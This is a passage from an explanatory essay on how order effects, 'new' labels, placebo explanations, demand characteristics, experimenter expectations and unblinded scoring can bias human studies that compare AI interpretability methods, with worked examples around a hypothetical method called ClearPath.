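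That explanation is plausible, but students who began with the weaknesses also worked on the rules where the tool helped least while they were still fresh. This may have reduced their mistakes regardless of what they thought of the tool. Order had no significant effect on how many searches students made per rule, how long they took, or how well they predicted the tool's output. Their predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

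*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments on people who correct a model's explanations. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box showing where an image classifier had supposedly found the face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

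The first experiment tested order within a single session of 40 images. The model's boxes were right 60% of the time for all 359 participants, but accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The quality of participants' corrections was almost identical across the groups, with average overlaps with the true position of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either.

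One small effect appeared when the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. The boxes of participants who had seen many early mistakes overlapped less with the model's, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.24 in both other groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early information has more influence than later information. Participants seemed unaware of it, since their ratings of the model showed no such difference.

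In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The boxes in the first session were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Agreement with the model differed greatly in the first session (0.42, 0.57 and 0.70) but hardly at all in the second (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61). Corrections were equally accurate overall, though accuracy on wrong boxes differed by a point or two, which may have been noise. The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update, and conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for this way of correcting models.

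Both studies found that early mistakes make people rely less on a system, but their estimates of the effect differ. Pesenti and colleagues' larger samples are a reason to give their estimate more weight for tasks like theirs. However, someone looking at a photograph can usually see whether a box surrounds a face, whatever the model did earlier, while Nourani and colleagues' students could check the tool only by watching more videos. First impressions may matter more when people can't easily check an answer themselves, as is usually the case in scalable oversight. This would fit the small effect on difficult images.

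Pesenti and colleagues also used a single fixed sequence of images for each group, so their results could depend partly on which images came early.

### Speaking first or last

In a debate, one side has to speak first. Psychologists have studied for decades whether it is better to speak first (primacy) or last (recency). The overview *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes research by Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale in the 1950s, when some experiments found primacy, some found recency and others found neither.

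LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a 1959 experiment in which Miller and Campbell tested whether timing could explain order effects. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that each side's material formed a single block, then varied the delay between the blocks and the delay before the verdict. When a week separated the blocks and people gave their verdict immediately after the second, the side that spoke last had the advantage. The first side had the advantage when people received both blocks together and gave their verdict a week later. Neither side had a clear advantage when there were no delays or when there were both.

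Forgetting can explain this pattern, because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If someone reads the two arguments a week apart, they remember the second much better right after reading it. If they read both back to back, the two memories have faded about equally a week later, so any lasting advantage of the first argument can appear.

Some later courtroom experiments found primacy. Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that earlier studies had not simulated courtroom procedure properly. An experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial but varied the order of witnesses and testimony found primacy where earlier work had found recency. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion*, people read the same positive and negative news stories about a case in different orders. As they read, the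 latest stories had more influence on which side they thought was ahead, but the earliest had more influence on their verdicts. A researcher who asks debate judges for a running opinion could therefore find recency in those opinions and primacy in the final verdicts from the same session.

Many judges in AI debate experiments read both sides in one sitting and answer immediately. Miller and Campbell's results suggest little order effect in that case, but the later experiments mean we can't safely assume there is none. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time if order had no effect, and speaking last adds 5 percentage points to a side's chance of winning. Accuracy will be 75% if the correct side always speaks last and 65% if it always speaks first. Consultancy has only one speaker and therefore no matching bias, so a comparison of debate with consultancy will be off by the full 5 points.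 Letting the correct side speak first in a random half of the debates returns expected accuracy to 70%.

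## Labels, expectations and the wish to please the researcher

Even if the inventor of ClearPath balanced the order and sides of the two methods, the screens would still say "ClearPath" and "Baseline", and she would still be in the room. The labels can lead participants to believe that one method is new and probably better, which may change how clear its explanations seem. Participants may also tell from her manner which result she hopes for and adjust what they are willing to tell her. Both effects usually favour the new method. Balancing order and side doesn't cancel these effects, because the label and her preference stay with the same method wherever it appears.

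### Identical tools labelled "old" and "new"

In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) measured how much a label alone can affect people's preferences. Each of their 48 participants compared two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features such as colour and font, but the researchers labelled one "old" and the other "new". They counterbalanced the order of the technologies, the cosmetic versions, the labels and the positions, so a nicer colour or more practice can't explain an overall preference for "new".

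Up to 77% of participants (37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new". This is the highest figure in the study, so it overstates the typical effect, but chance would rarely produce a split 3.8 standard errors from even.

A label can be added to the Bradley–Terry model in the same way as position, as an extra term, λ, in the log-odds. For a split of 37 to 11 between identical tools, λ is ln(37/11), or about 1.2. The position bias in HelpSteer2 was at most about 0.13 on the same scale. If λ stayed at 1.2 when the options really differed, a method that would win 40% of unlabelled choices would win 69% with the "new" label. But λ may well be smaller when the options differ, since Ma and colleagues' participants had little besides the label and the colours to base a preference on.

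The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher, but this is weaker evidence of a label effect because people normally give higher ratings to what they prefer.

Performance changed less. Participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and their error rates were up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard. These are relative changes, so someone who normally missed 5 targets in 100 would miss about 4.5. Perhaps people take a little more care with a tool they expect to be good.

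The researchers also measured technology readiness, meaning how inclined people are to adopt and trust new technology. It predicted how skilled participants were, but the label still influenced the judgments of those who scored high. Recruiting technically confident people, such as other AI researchers, is therefore unlikely to remove the label's effect.

Neutral names are an easy remedy. The ClearPath screens could show "Method 1" and "Method 2", with the numbers assigned at random for each participant in case people assume that 2 is the newer version. The invitation and instructions also need to avoid words such as "baseline", "ours" and "improved". Neutral names don't help when participants recognise a method from its output, as interpretability researchers often could.

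### Placebo AI

In medicine, a placebo effect is a change caused by what people expect of a treatment. Ma and colleagues regard the effect of a "new" label as a placebo effect. They cite medical research in which the same treatment usually seemed more effective when doctors presented it as a new, experimental drug than when it served as the control.

They also summarise studies of AI systems that people only believed to be present or improved. Denisova and Cairns found that simple instructions could convince players that a video game had an enhanced, adaptive AI when it had none. When Kosch and colleagues told people that a system had sophisticated adaptive AI, people's expectations and evaluations of it changed, although it gave them no functional help. Pataranutaporn and colleagues described an AI as caring, manipulative or neutral, and the description changed how people perceived and interacted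 with it.

In an auditing study, auditors who believe they have a powerful new tool may search for longer before giving up than a control group that knows it has no tool. If the auditors with the tool find more faults, its output may have helped them, or their confidence in it may have made them persist. Giving every auditor the same amount of time would remove part of this difference, but some could still search more intensively than others.

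### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the model. For ClearPath, the researcher could show sentences that the method had written about other messages. They would have the same length, style and vocabulary as the real explanations. With three groups, she could then divide the total effect into two parts:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

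The first part is the effect of having an explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. Suppose people correctly predict 12 of the filter's 20 decisions with no explanation, 13 with a placebo and 16 with the real sentences. ClearPath then adds four correct predictions, one from the presence of an explanation and three from its content.

A placebo sentence about another message may mislead participants. If it lowered the placebo score to 10, the gap between real and placebo would be six, overstating how much ClearPath helps. An empty sentence, such as "the filter blocked this message because it met the criteria for blocking", won't mislead anyone, but participants may notice that it is empty and stop expecting anything from it, so it would no longer work as a placebo.

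Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo in an experiment with 796 online workers. Each worker made ten comparisons between two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and said which model would be more accurate. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better.

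The explanations were bar charts showing the weight of each feature, such as the number of bedrooms. Each worker saw charts from only one of four sources. Two were simple linear models, ridge and lasso regression, whose own coefficients served as the explanation. The third was SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a more complex model's prediction. The fourth was the placebo, which used random weights in charts of the same style. About half of the workers saw models trained on a "dense" set of 19 features, and the rest saw models trained on a "sparse" set with eight more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

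| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

People who saw random weights on sparse data identified the better model 60.2% of the time, even though the weights contained no information about which model was better. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these workers chose the model with the smaller displayed error, against the instructions. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, which is very close to the results with random weights. The researchers present this explanation as speculation that needs its own experiment.

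Without the placebo group, a reader would compare each method with guessing. On sparse data, SHAP scored 19.5 points above guessing but only 9.3 above the placebo, and Lasso regression scored 4.3 points above guessing but 5.9 below the placebo. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether having a chart made people better or worse at the task.

### Demand characteristics

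In 1959, the psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of demand characteristics, the cues participants use to work out what a researcher expects. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) explains that Orne counted the setting, the instructions, the experimenter, the procedure and rumours about the experiment among these cues. In a 1962 article, summarised in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), Orne argued that participants try to be "good subjects" by behaving as they think the researcher expects.

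*Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes demand characteristics, which are cues, from the effects those cues can have on a study's results through participants' beliefs. A cue biases the results only if participants notice it, draw a conclusion from it, and are willing and able to act on that conclusion. Some people guess wrong, some don't care, and a few may resent the researcher and try to spoil the result.

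Dell and colleagues measured the effect in 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore. The interviewer said she was trying to improve video players on phones. She played a 21-second music clip on each of two phones, in random order, and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. She said that one of the phones "uses my new player".

In the first experiment, the two clips and the two phones were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the player presented as the interviewer's, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Half of the men were students at an elite scientific institute and half were auto rickshaw drivers. One interviewer was local, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers. The drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's player by 35 to 7 and the local interviewer's by 19 to 9.

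The five-to-one ratio is imprecise because only seven men chose the other phone. If two of the 35 had also chosen it, the ratio would have been 3.7. The difference between the two interviewers was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

In the second experiment, with another 250 men, one clip was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer didn't associate herself with either clip, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When she said that the worse clip used her player, 10 of 50 students preferred it. Among the drivers, 18 of 50 preferred it with the local interviewer and 27 of 50 with the foreign one, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer would not have learned from these drivers' answers that the other clip was better. Her translator was also present, so the drivers may have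 been responding to her status, to the second person or to both.

Many participants gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical clips, such as smoother motion or less pixelation. These comments are weak evidence of what the men privately thought, because they were explaining themselves to the person whose product they had just praised. Dell and colleagues conclude that the participants seemed to believe what they said. That may be true, and it would match the shoppers who gave reasons for choosing between identical stockings.

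The phrase "my new player" also combines two cues, ownership and newness. Ma and colleagues found that "new" can have a large effect without any hint of ownership. The students in the first experiment preferred the interviewer's player by 49 to 25, a smaller lead than 37 to 11, so the word "new" might explain their whole preference. It can't explain why the drivers responded more strongly to the foreign interviewer, if that difference is real, because both interviewers used the same words.

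### Effects on performance

Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, tested whether demand characteristics affect only opinions and whether computerised experiments are largely safe from them, as researchers often assume. In their first experiment, they led participants to believe that they were evaluating a keyboard based on research, and these participants typed better and reported a better experience. As with the video player, the cue may have worked by making people want to help the researchers or expect a better keyboard.

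The second experiment was a thought experiment about the illusion of body ownership, in which people in virtual reality feel that a virtual body is their own. Its design hinted at the hypothesis, and participants gave answers that fitted the hypothesis even though they had not experienced the illusion. Questionnaire scores alone are therefore poor evidence that anyone experienced it. Iarygina and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics are a serious problem even in fully automated experiments.

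Interpretability researchers could use this design as a cheap check by describing the ClearPath study to people who have never seen an explanation from either method and asking them to guess the ratings. If the guesses reproduced the half-point lead that participants gave ClearPath, researchers could not conclude from that lead that ClearPath's sentences were clearer.

### Experiments that found no effect

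The best evidence against large demand effects comes from online experiments in which researchers deliberately revealed their hypotheses. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. One experiment asked people to choose between two news items from outlets with different political leanings. Before they chose, some respondents learned that the researchers expected people to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated

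(treatment effect among informed people) − (treatment effect among uninformed people)

If people had been helping the researchers, this difference would have been positive. It was indistinguishable from zero in every experiment except one version of the news experiment, where knowing the hypothesis seemed to make people slightly less likely to confirm it. This did not happen again in the second version. In one of the surveys, the researchers gave different groups opposite hypotheses, and this made no difference either.

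The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by 5. It had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company. Some people can evidently produce the desired result when they have a reason to, but they usually don't try to.

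Inattention is part of the explanation. About a third of uninformed respondents could pick the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and in the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If 20 extra people in every 100 learn the hypothesis, and each shifts their answer by 10 points to help the researcher, the average shifts by only 2 points, which is hard to detect. Mummolo and Peterson's conclusion is convincing for ordinary online surveys, but less reassuring about a specialist who spends hours with one researcher's auditing tool and can hardly avoid learning what it is for.

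Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 2,254 people in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. The experiments used a moral dilemma, an attempt to change attitudes towards a group, and a game in which people share money with a stranger. Telling participants the hypothesis significantly changed what they thought the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' judgments, attitudes or behaviour.

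Despite these null results, explicit cues can affect responses. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants such cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied enough between studies that a new study could easily have a much larger effect than the average, or none.

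### Whether setting and type of outcome explain the disagreement

An obvious difference between these studies is that Dell and colleagues' interviewers stood in front of the participants, while Mummolo and Peterson's respondents were alone with a screen. Disappointing someone in person is more awkward than disappointing an anonymous research team, and a researcher who is present can also reveal her hopes through her tone and expression. A study in Sierra Leone by Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi supports this explanation. It showed that a white foreigner's presence distorted how much people gave away in a sharing game, according to *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018).

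But setting can't be the whole explanation, because Iarygina and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in automated experiments. A direct test would give the same task and cue to one group in person and another online, and none of these studies did that. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compared students from a university laboratory's usual pool with workers from two online platforms, and found small responses to strong cues in all three groups. But the students also took part online, so the study compared kinds of people rather than settings.

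Expectation effects seem to depend more on whether participants can change an outcome by trying harder than on whether it measures preference or performance. Ma and colleagues did find that labels changed preferences more than performance. But Mummolo and Peterson studied opinions and choices and found no demand effect, while Iarygina and colleagues found that a cue improved typing. Most people can type more carefully or search a model for longer, but they can't do much to improve a prediction if the explanation gives them no useful information. Objective scores therefore protect better against these effects in a short prediction task than in an open-ended audit.

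Another possible explanation is that some studies made it easier for participants to help the researcher. Dell and colleagues' participants knew which phone the interviewer favoured, and in the first experiment they had no real difference to judge by. In many survey experiments, each person sees only one version of the question, so to help the researcher they would have to work out what the other group saw and which way their own answer should differ. The news experiment is an exception, because respondents saw both options and some knew which one the researchers expected them to choose. They still didn't help, perhaps because they already had strong views about news outlets.

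The evidence is consistent with both the setting and how easily participants can help the researcher affecting their answers, though nobody has tested the two together. A safety researcher who sits beside colleagues and asks which of two similar explanations is clearer has recreated most of the conditions of the Bangalore study. Her results are much less likely to reflect a wish to please her if strangers work online, each with one method, and are scored on how many predictions they get right.

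### Pushing participants both ways

Researchers usually can't tell how strongly participants want to please them, so de Quidt and colleagues propose deliberately creating this pressure and measuring its effect. Researchers randomly assign participants to be told either that a higher response than normal is expected or that a lower one is. If these cues are at least as strong as any hints already in the study, the average response people would have given without any pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

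Suppose the inventor of ClearPath tests her two methods on separate groups, who rate clarity from 1 to 7. She divides each group into three and obtains these averages:

| Method | Told to expect low ratings | Told nothing | Told to expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearPath | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Highlighting | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The ordinary result is a lead of 5.2 − 4.5 = 0.7 for ClearPath. The limits come from pushing the two methods in opposite directions:

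lowest lead = 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3

highest lead = 5.4 − 4.4 = 1.0

She would report that ClearPath leads by 0.7, and by between 0.3 and 1.0 after allowing for demand effects, a range entirely above zero. In practice the range must be somewhat wider, because each average also has random error.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. If politeness raised both methods' ratings by the same amount, it would cancel out and the lead of 0.7 would be correct. The lower limit allows for participants having been generous to ClearPath and harsh to highlighting. A researcher worried only about an exaggerated lead can save money by running just the two groups that give the lower limit.

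The result depends on how strong the cues are. De Quidt and colleagues tested weak and strong cues in online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or choosing how much to invest. With the weak cue, participants read that the researchers expected people to do more, or less, than they normally would. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With the strong cue, participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing so, and the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. If strong cues moved every rating in the ClearPath example by half a point, the interval would run from −0.3 to 1.7 and would no longer rule out that highlighting is better.

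Large effects can remain detectable even under the strong cue. In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a performance bonus or for no extra pay. In the 2017 working-paper version, the interval for the bonus's effect under the strong cues was wide, from 0.25 to 1.35 standard deviations, but excluded zero.

The method assumes that people who respond to the cue mostly follow it. To check this, the researchers gave about 1,000 people the same task twice, first without a cue and then with a strong one. Around 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% moved the other way.

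Winichakul and colleagues tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a finding by using the strong cues to push the two conditions of each comparison in opposite directions. The cues did not erase or reverse any of three well-established effects. In a fourth comparison, where earlier research had found no difference, they produced a statistically significant difference in both of the larger online samples, but not among the 236 students. The same risk applies when a study compares two equally good explanation methods. A small push can make one method appear better, and a larger sample makes that false difference more likely to be statistically significant.

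The method is harder to use in person, because a sentence on a screen may be a weaker cue than an inventor in the room. Dell and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough comparison with de Quidt and colleagues' results, though the tasks differ too much for an exact one. If each choice of the interviewer's player counts as 1, each choice of the other as −1 and "the same" as 0, the average lean towards the interviewer was 0.39 standard deviations. Among drivers with the foreign interviewer, it was 0.77. Both figures are larger than the average gap between de Quidt and colleagues' two weak-cue groups, and 0.77 is also larger than the average gap for the strong cue. Limits based on a weak online cue could therefore easily miss the true answer in a face-to-face study.

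The interval also doesn't cover label effects. Someone who honestly finds ClearPath clearer because it is called "new" isn't trying to please anyone. Telling her what the researcher expects therefore doesn't show how she would have rated it under a neutral name.

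## Blinding the people who run, score and analyse a study

Even when the methods' names are hidden from participants, the inventor of ClearPath can still influence the results because she knows which method each person is using. She can explain ClearPath more warmly, score its users more generously and choose analyses that favour it. She may also give more help to people who struggle with it than to people who struggle with highlighting.

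A researcher's expectations can unintentionally change how participants behave, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. An assessor's expectations can also change the scores they give, which medical researchers call observer bias.

### Rats said to be bright or dull

*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment on the effect of experimenters' expectations, which Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963. Twelve psychology students each received five laboratory rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats had been bred for brightness in mazes, and the other six that theirs would do badly for genetic reasons. The rats were actually assigned at random. The "bright" rats did better from the start, and some of the "dull" ones wouldn't leave the starting position.

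Students with "bright" rats later said they had handled them more, and more gently, and had been friendlier and more enthusiastic. This treatment may explain the difference, but the students answered after seeing how well their rats did, and people may be friendlier to a rat that performs well.

Although there were 60 rats, only 12 people held the expectations, so a few skilled handlers in one group could have affected the result. A second experiment, in which Rosenthal and Lawson had students train rats to press a lever for a reward, makes this explanation less likely. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, reports that every group with "bright" rats performed better than the groups with "dull" ones. The individual differences were too small to be statistically significant, but pooling the five classes gave a significant result (p = 0.02).

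These experiments can't fully separate how students treated the rats from how they recorded the results. Born describes an experiment that isolates scoring. 157 veterinary students counted friendly and hostile interactions between pigs in two copies of the same video, one of them mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. One copy was labelled as showing pigs bred to be sociable. The researchers counterbalanced the viewing order and which copy had the "sociable" label. Students counted more friendly interactions and fewer hostile ones when they believed the pigs were sociable, a combined effect of 0.62 standard deviations. The students had no stake in the result, unlike an inventor who scores her own method.

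### How an expectation reaches participants

A fixed script doesn't prevent expectancy effects if a person reads it aloud. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, describe experiments in which student experimenters asked participants to rate how successful people in photographs looked. The researchers led some experimenters to expect high ratings and others low ones. Both groups tended to get the ratings they expected, although everyone read out the same instructions. A screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect. In a study by Adair and Epstein, tape recordings of the experimenters' voices influenced new participants as much as the experimenters had in person.

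Rosnow and Rosenthal also summarise 345 studies of expectancy effects in eight research areas. In the median area, 39% of results were statistically significant in the predicted direction, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The average effect was smallest in laboratory interviews (0.14 standard deviations) and reaction-time studies (0.17), and largest in judgments of physical stimuli (1.05) and animal learning (1.73).

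Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would inflate these averages. The median effect was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are more likely to remain available when they find no effect, and 0.82 in all other studies. The dissertation figure is probably the better guide, and it is still large enough to matter when comparing two similar explanation methods.

Giving instructions through software removes the experimenter's voice, face and any unplanned help, but *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein et al., 2012) points out that the screen can still contain cues. When a person is needed, for example to teach auditors a complicated tool, several assistants can share the sessions. If their expectations differ, their biases partly cancel out.

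Researchers can also vary the assistants' expectations deliberately, in what Rosnow and Rosenthal call an expectancy control design. Suppose half the assistants in the ClearPath study hear that ClearPath should win and half hear that highlighting should. If ClearPath leads by three correct predictions with the first group and by one with the second, the average lead is two, and the assistants' expectations shifted it by one in either direction.

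### A stopwatch and a walking-speed experiment

In a 1996 experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that people who had worked with words related to old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. This is an example of priming, in which exposure to an idea influences later behaviour. The person timing the walk didn't know which words each participant had seen, but they reported no such precaution for the experimenter who handed out the task. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) found that a glimpse of the materials was enough to identify the condition.

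Doyen and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 120 students. They used sealed envelopes to keep the experimenters blind and hidden infrared sensors to time the walk. The two groups took almost the same time, 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 after neutral ones.

They then recruited ten new experimenters to test five participants each, and told the experimenters which words each participant had seen. In an hour-long briefing, they told half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was an actor who behaved as predicted. The experimenters also timed participants with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable. The table gives the average times in seconds.

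| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

The stopwatch times supported whichever prediction the experimenter had heard, but the sensor times show that much of this was timing error. Among experimenters who expected faster walking, timing error shifted the difference in walking time between the two sets of words by 0.69 seconds. The sensors recorded a difference of 0.06 seconds in the opposite direction. Among experimenters who expected slower walking, the sensors also recorded most of the difference, so most of it was real.

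Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected it. The sensor data are weaker evidence for this than they may appear, because finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The gap between them was 0.37 seconds, which a rough calculation from the published figures puts at about 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of conventional significance. Each group also had only five experimenters, so the manner of one or two could have affected the result. The stopwatch errors are much clearer evidence of bias.

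### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Some medical trials have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, most of them subjective. They compared the assessors' odds ratios, meaning the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. With a bias of that size, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would find 0.51.

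Misclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to produce this bias. Suppose 100 people write a paragraph after using ClearPath and another 100 after using highlighting, and a blinded rater decides that 15 in each group understand the filter. The inventor agrees, except that she passes three more ClearPath paragraphs and fails three more highlighting ones. By her ratings, 18 people pass with ClearPath and 12 with highlighting, so the odds of passing are 1.6 times as high with ClearPath, even though she and the blinded rater agree on 97% of paragraphs. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that an unblinded rater is unbiased, because the few disagreements can all favour the same method.

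The results for rating scales are similar. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013) found that unblinded assessors in 16 trials with 2,854 patients made the treatment look better by 0.23 standard deviations. This exaggerated the effect by 68%, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%. A larger analysis by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, covering 66 trials with 9,451 patients, found an average exaggeration of 29%.

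### Why comparisons between trials disagree

Another way to measure the bias is to compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combines four studies of this kind and finds practically no difference, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). In 2020, Moustgaard and colleagues made this comparison across many meta-analyses and also found no average difference.

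This may be partly because the four studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, where observer bias is less likely. They also counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. If some of the assessors in those trials were blind, the blinded and unblinded groups would look more alike than they should.

Confounding is a more basic problem, because trials that blind their assessors may also differ from trials that don't in size, quality, patients and dose. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that trials described as double blind may have larger samples and better methods overall. Such differences can create an apparent effect of blinding or hide a real one. If unblinded assessors add 0.2 standard deviations to a treatment's apparent benefit, but the unblinded trials use a weaker dose with a true benefit 0.2 lower, the comparison will show no difference.

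Comparisons within a trial avoid this, because both assessors judge the same patients. But few trials have two assessors, and researchers may use two mainly where they expect bias. Some of the disagreement between assessors may also come from differences in information rather than expectations, because a surgeon who examines a patient can notice things that a blinded colleague can't see in a photograph.

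Some comparisons between trials do find a difference. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covers 224 oral health trials, and those that didn't blind both patients and assessors reported effects 0.19 standard deviations larger. The review *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, with low certainty from comparisons between trials and moderate certainty from comparisons within them.

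Comparisons within trials are better evidence than comparisons between trials that knowing the treatment changes an assessor's scores. Comparisons between trials cover more of medicine and are a reason not to assume that every unblinded trial exaggerates by a third. Individual trials can still be seriously biased when the average bias is near zero. Even among the 21 trials with two assessors, the ratio of odds ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so some unblinded assessors made the treatment look worse.

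A safety researcher could measure how much method names bias the ratings in her study by recruiting several outside raters and randomly choosing which of them see the names. If her method, ClearPath, leads by 0.6 points among raters who see the names and by 0.2 among those who don't, seeing the names added 0.4 points to its lead. Randomising the raters is better than comparing her ratings with one outsider's, because the outsider might also differ from her in strictness or expertise.

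### When the output gives the method away

Removing the names may not be enough to keep raters blind. People who used ClearPath may write long paragraphs that often use "because", while people who used highlighting list suspicious words. In a direct comparison of explanations, one method may always produce a single sentence and the other a bulleted list. Born uses the poker term "tell" for a feature like this, which reveals the group but is unrelated to the outcome of interest.

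Raters can be biased even if they don't know which method is which. As Born points out, someone who knows only that certain samples belong together may give them similar scores, which is another reason to show raters the paragraphs in random order. A template and a word limit can remove some clues to the method, and an editor who doesn't know the hypothesis can replace each method's vocabulary with neutral words. Heavy editing is risky because a method's format may be part of what makes it clear, so a study of whether people understand bulleted explanations better has to keep the bullets.

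Born also suggests "max blinding", in which the rater doesn't know the aim of the experiment. She may still notice two styles of paragraph, but she won't know which one the researcher hopes will win.

### Testing whether blinding held

To check blinding, researchers can ask raters which method they think produced an output. The statistician Heejung Bang and her colleagues proposed an index that summarises the answers separately for each arm, meaning each group in the comparison:

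Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

An index of 1 means everyone guessed right, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. Suppose 40 raters each read a ClearPath paragraph, and 24 guess ClearPath, eight guess highlighting and eight are unsure. The index is (24 − 8)/40 = 0.4. Researchers would expect this result if 16 raters recognised the method, another 16 guessed at random and split evenly, and eight were unsure. With only 40 raters, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.65.

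Each arm needs its own index because the combined guesses can look random when they aren't. If every rater guesses "ClearPath" whatever they read, half of all guesses are right, as they would be by chance. The separate indices are 1 for ClearPath and −1 for highlighting, which shows that raters had a strong default guess but couldn't tell the methods apart.

An index above zero doesn't prove that blinding failed, because raters may guess correctly from a real difference in quality. Suppose raters can't recognise either style but assume that good paragraphs come from ClearPath. If 70% of ClearPath paragraphs and 40% of highlighting paragraphs are good, the index is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for ClearPath and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for highlighting. The ClearPath index is the same as in the earlier example, even though these raters couldn't recognise its style.

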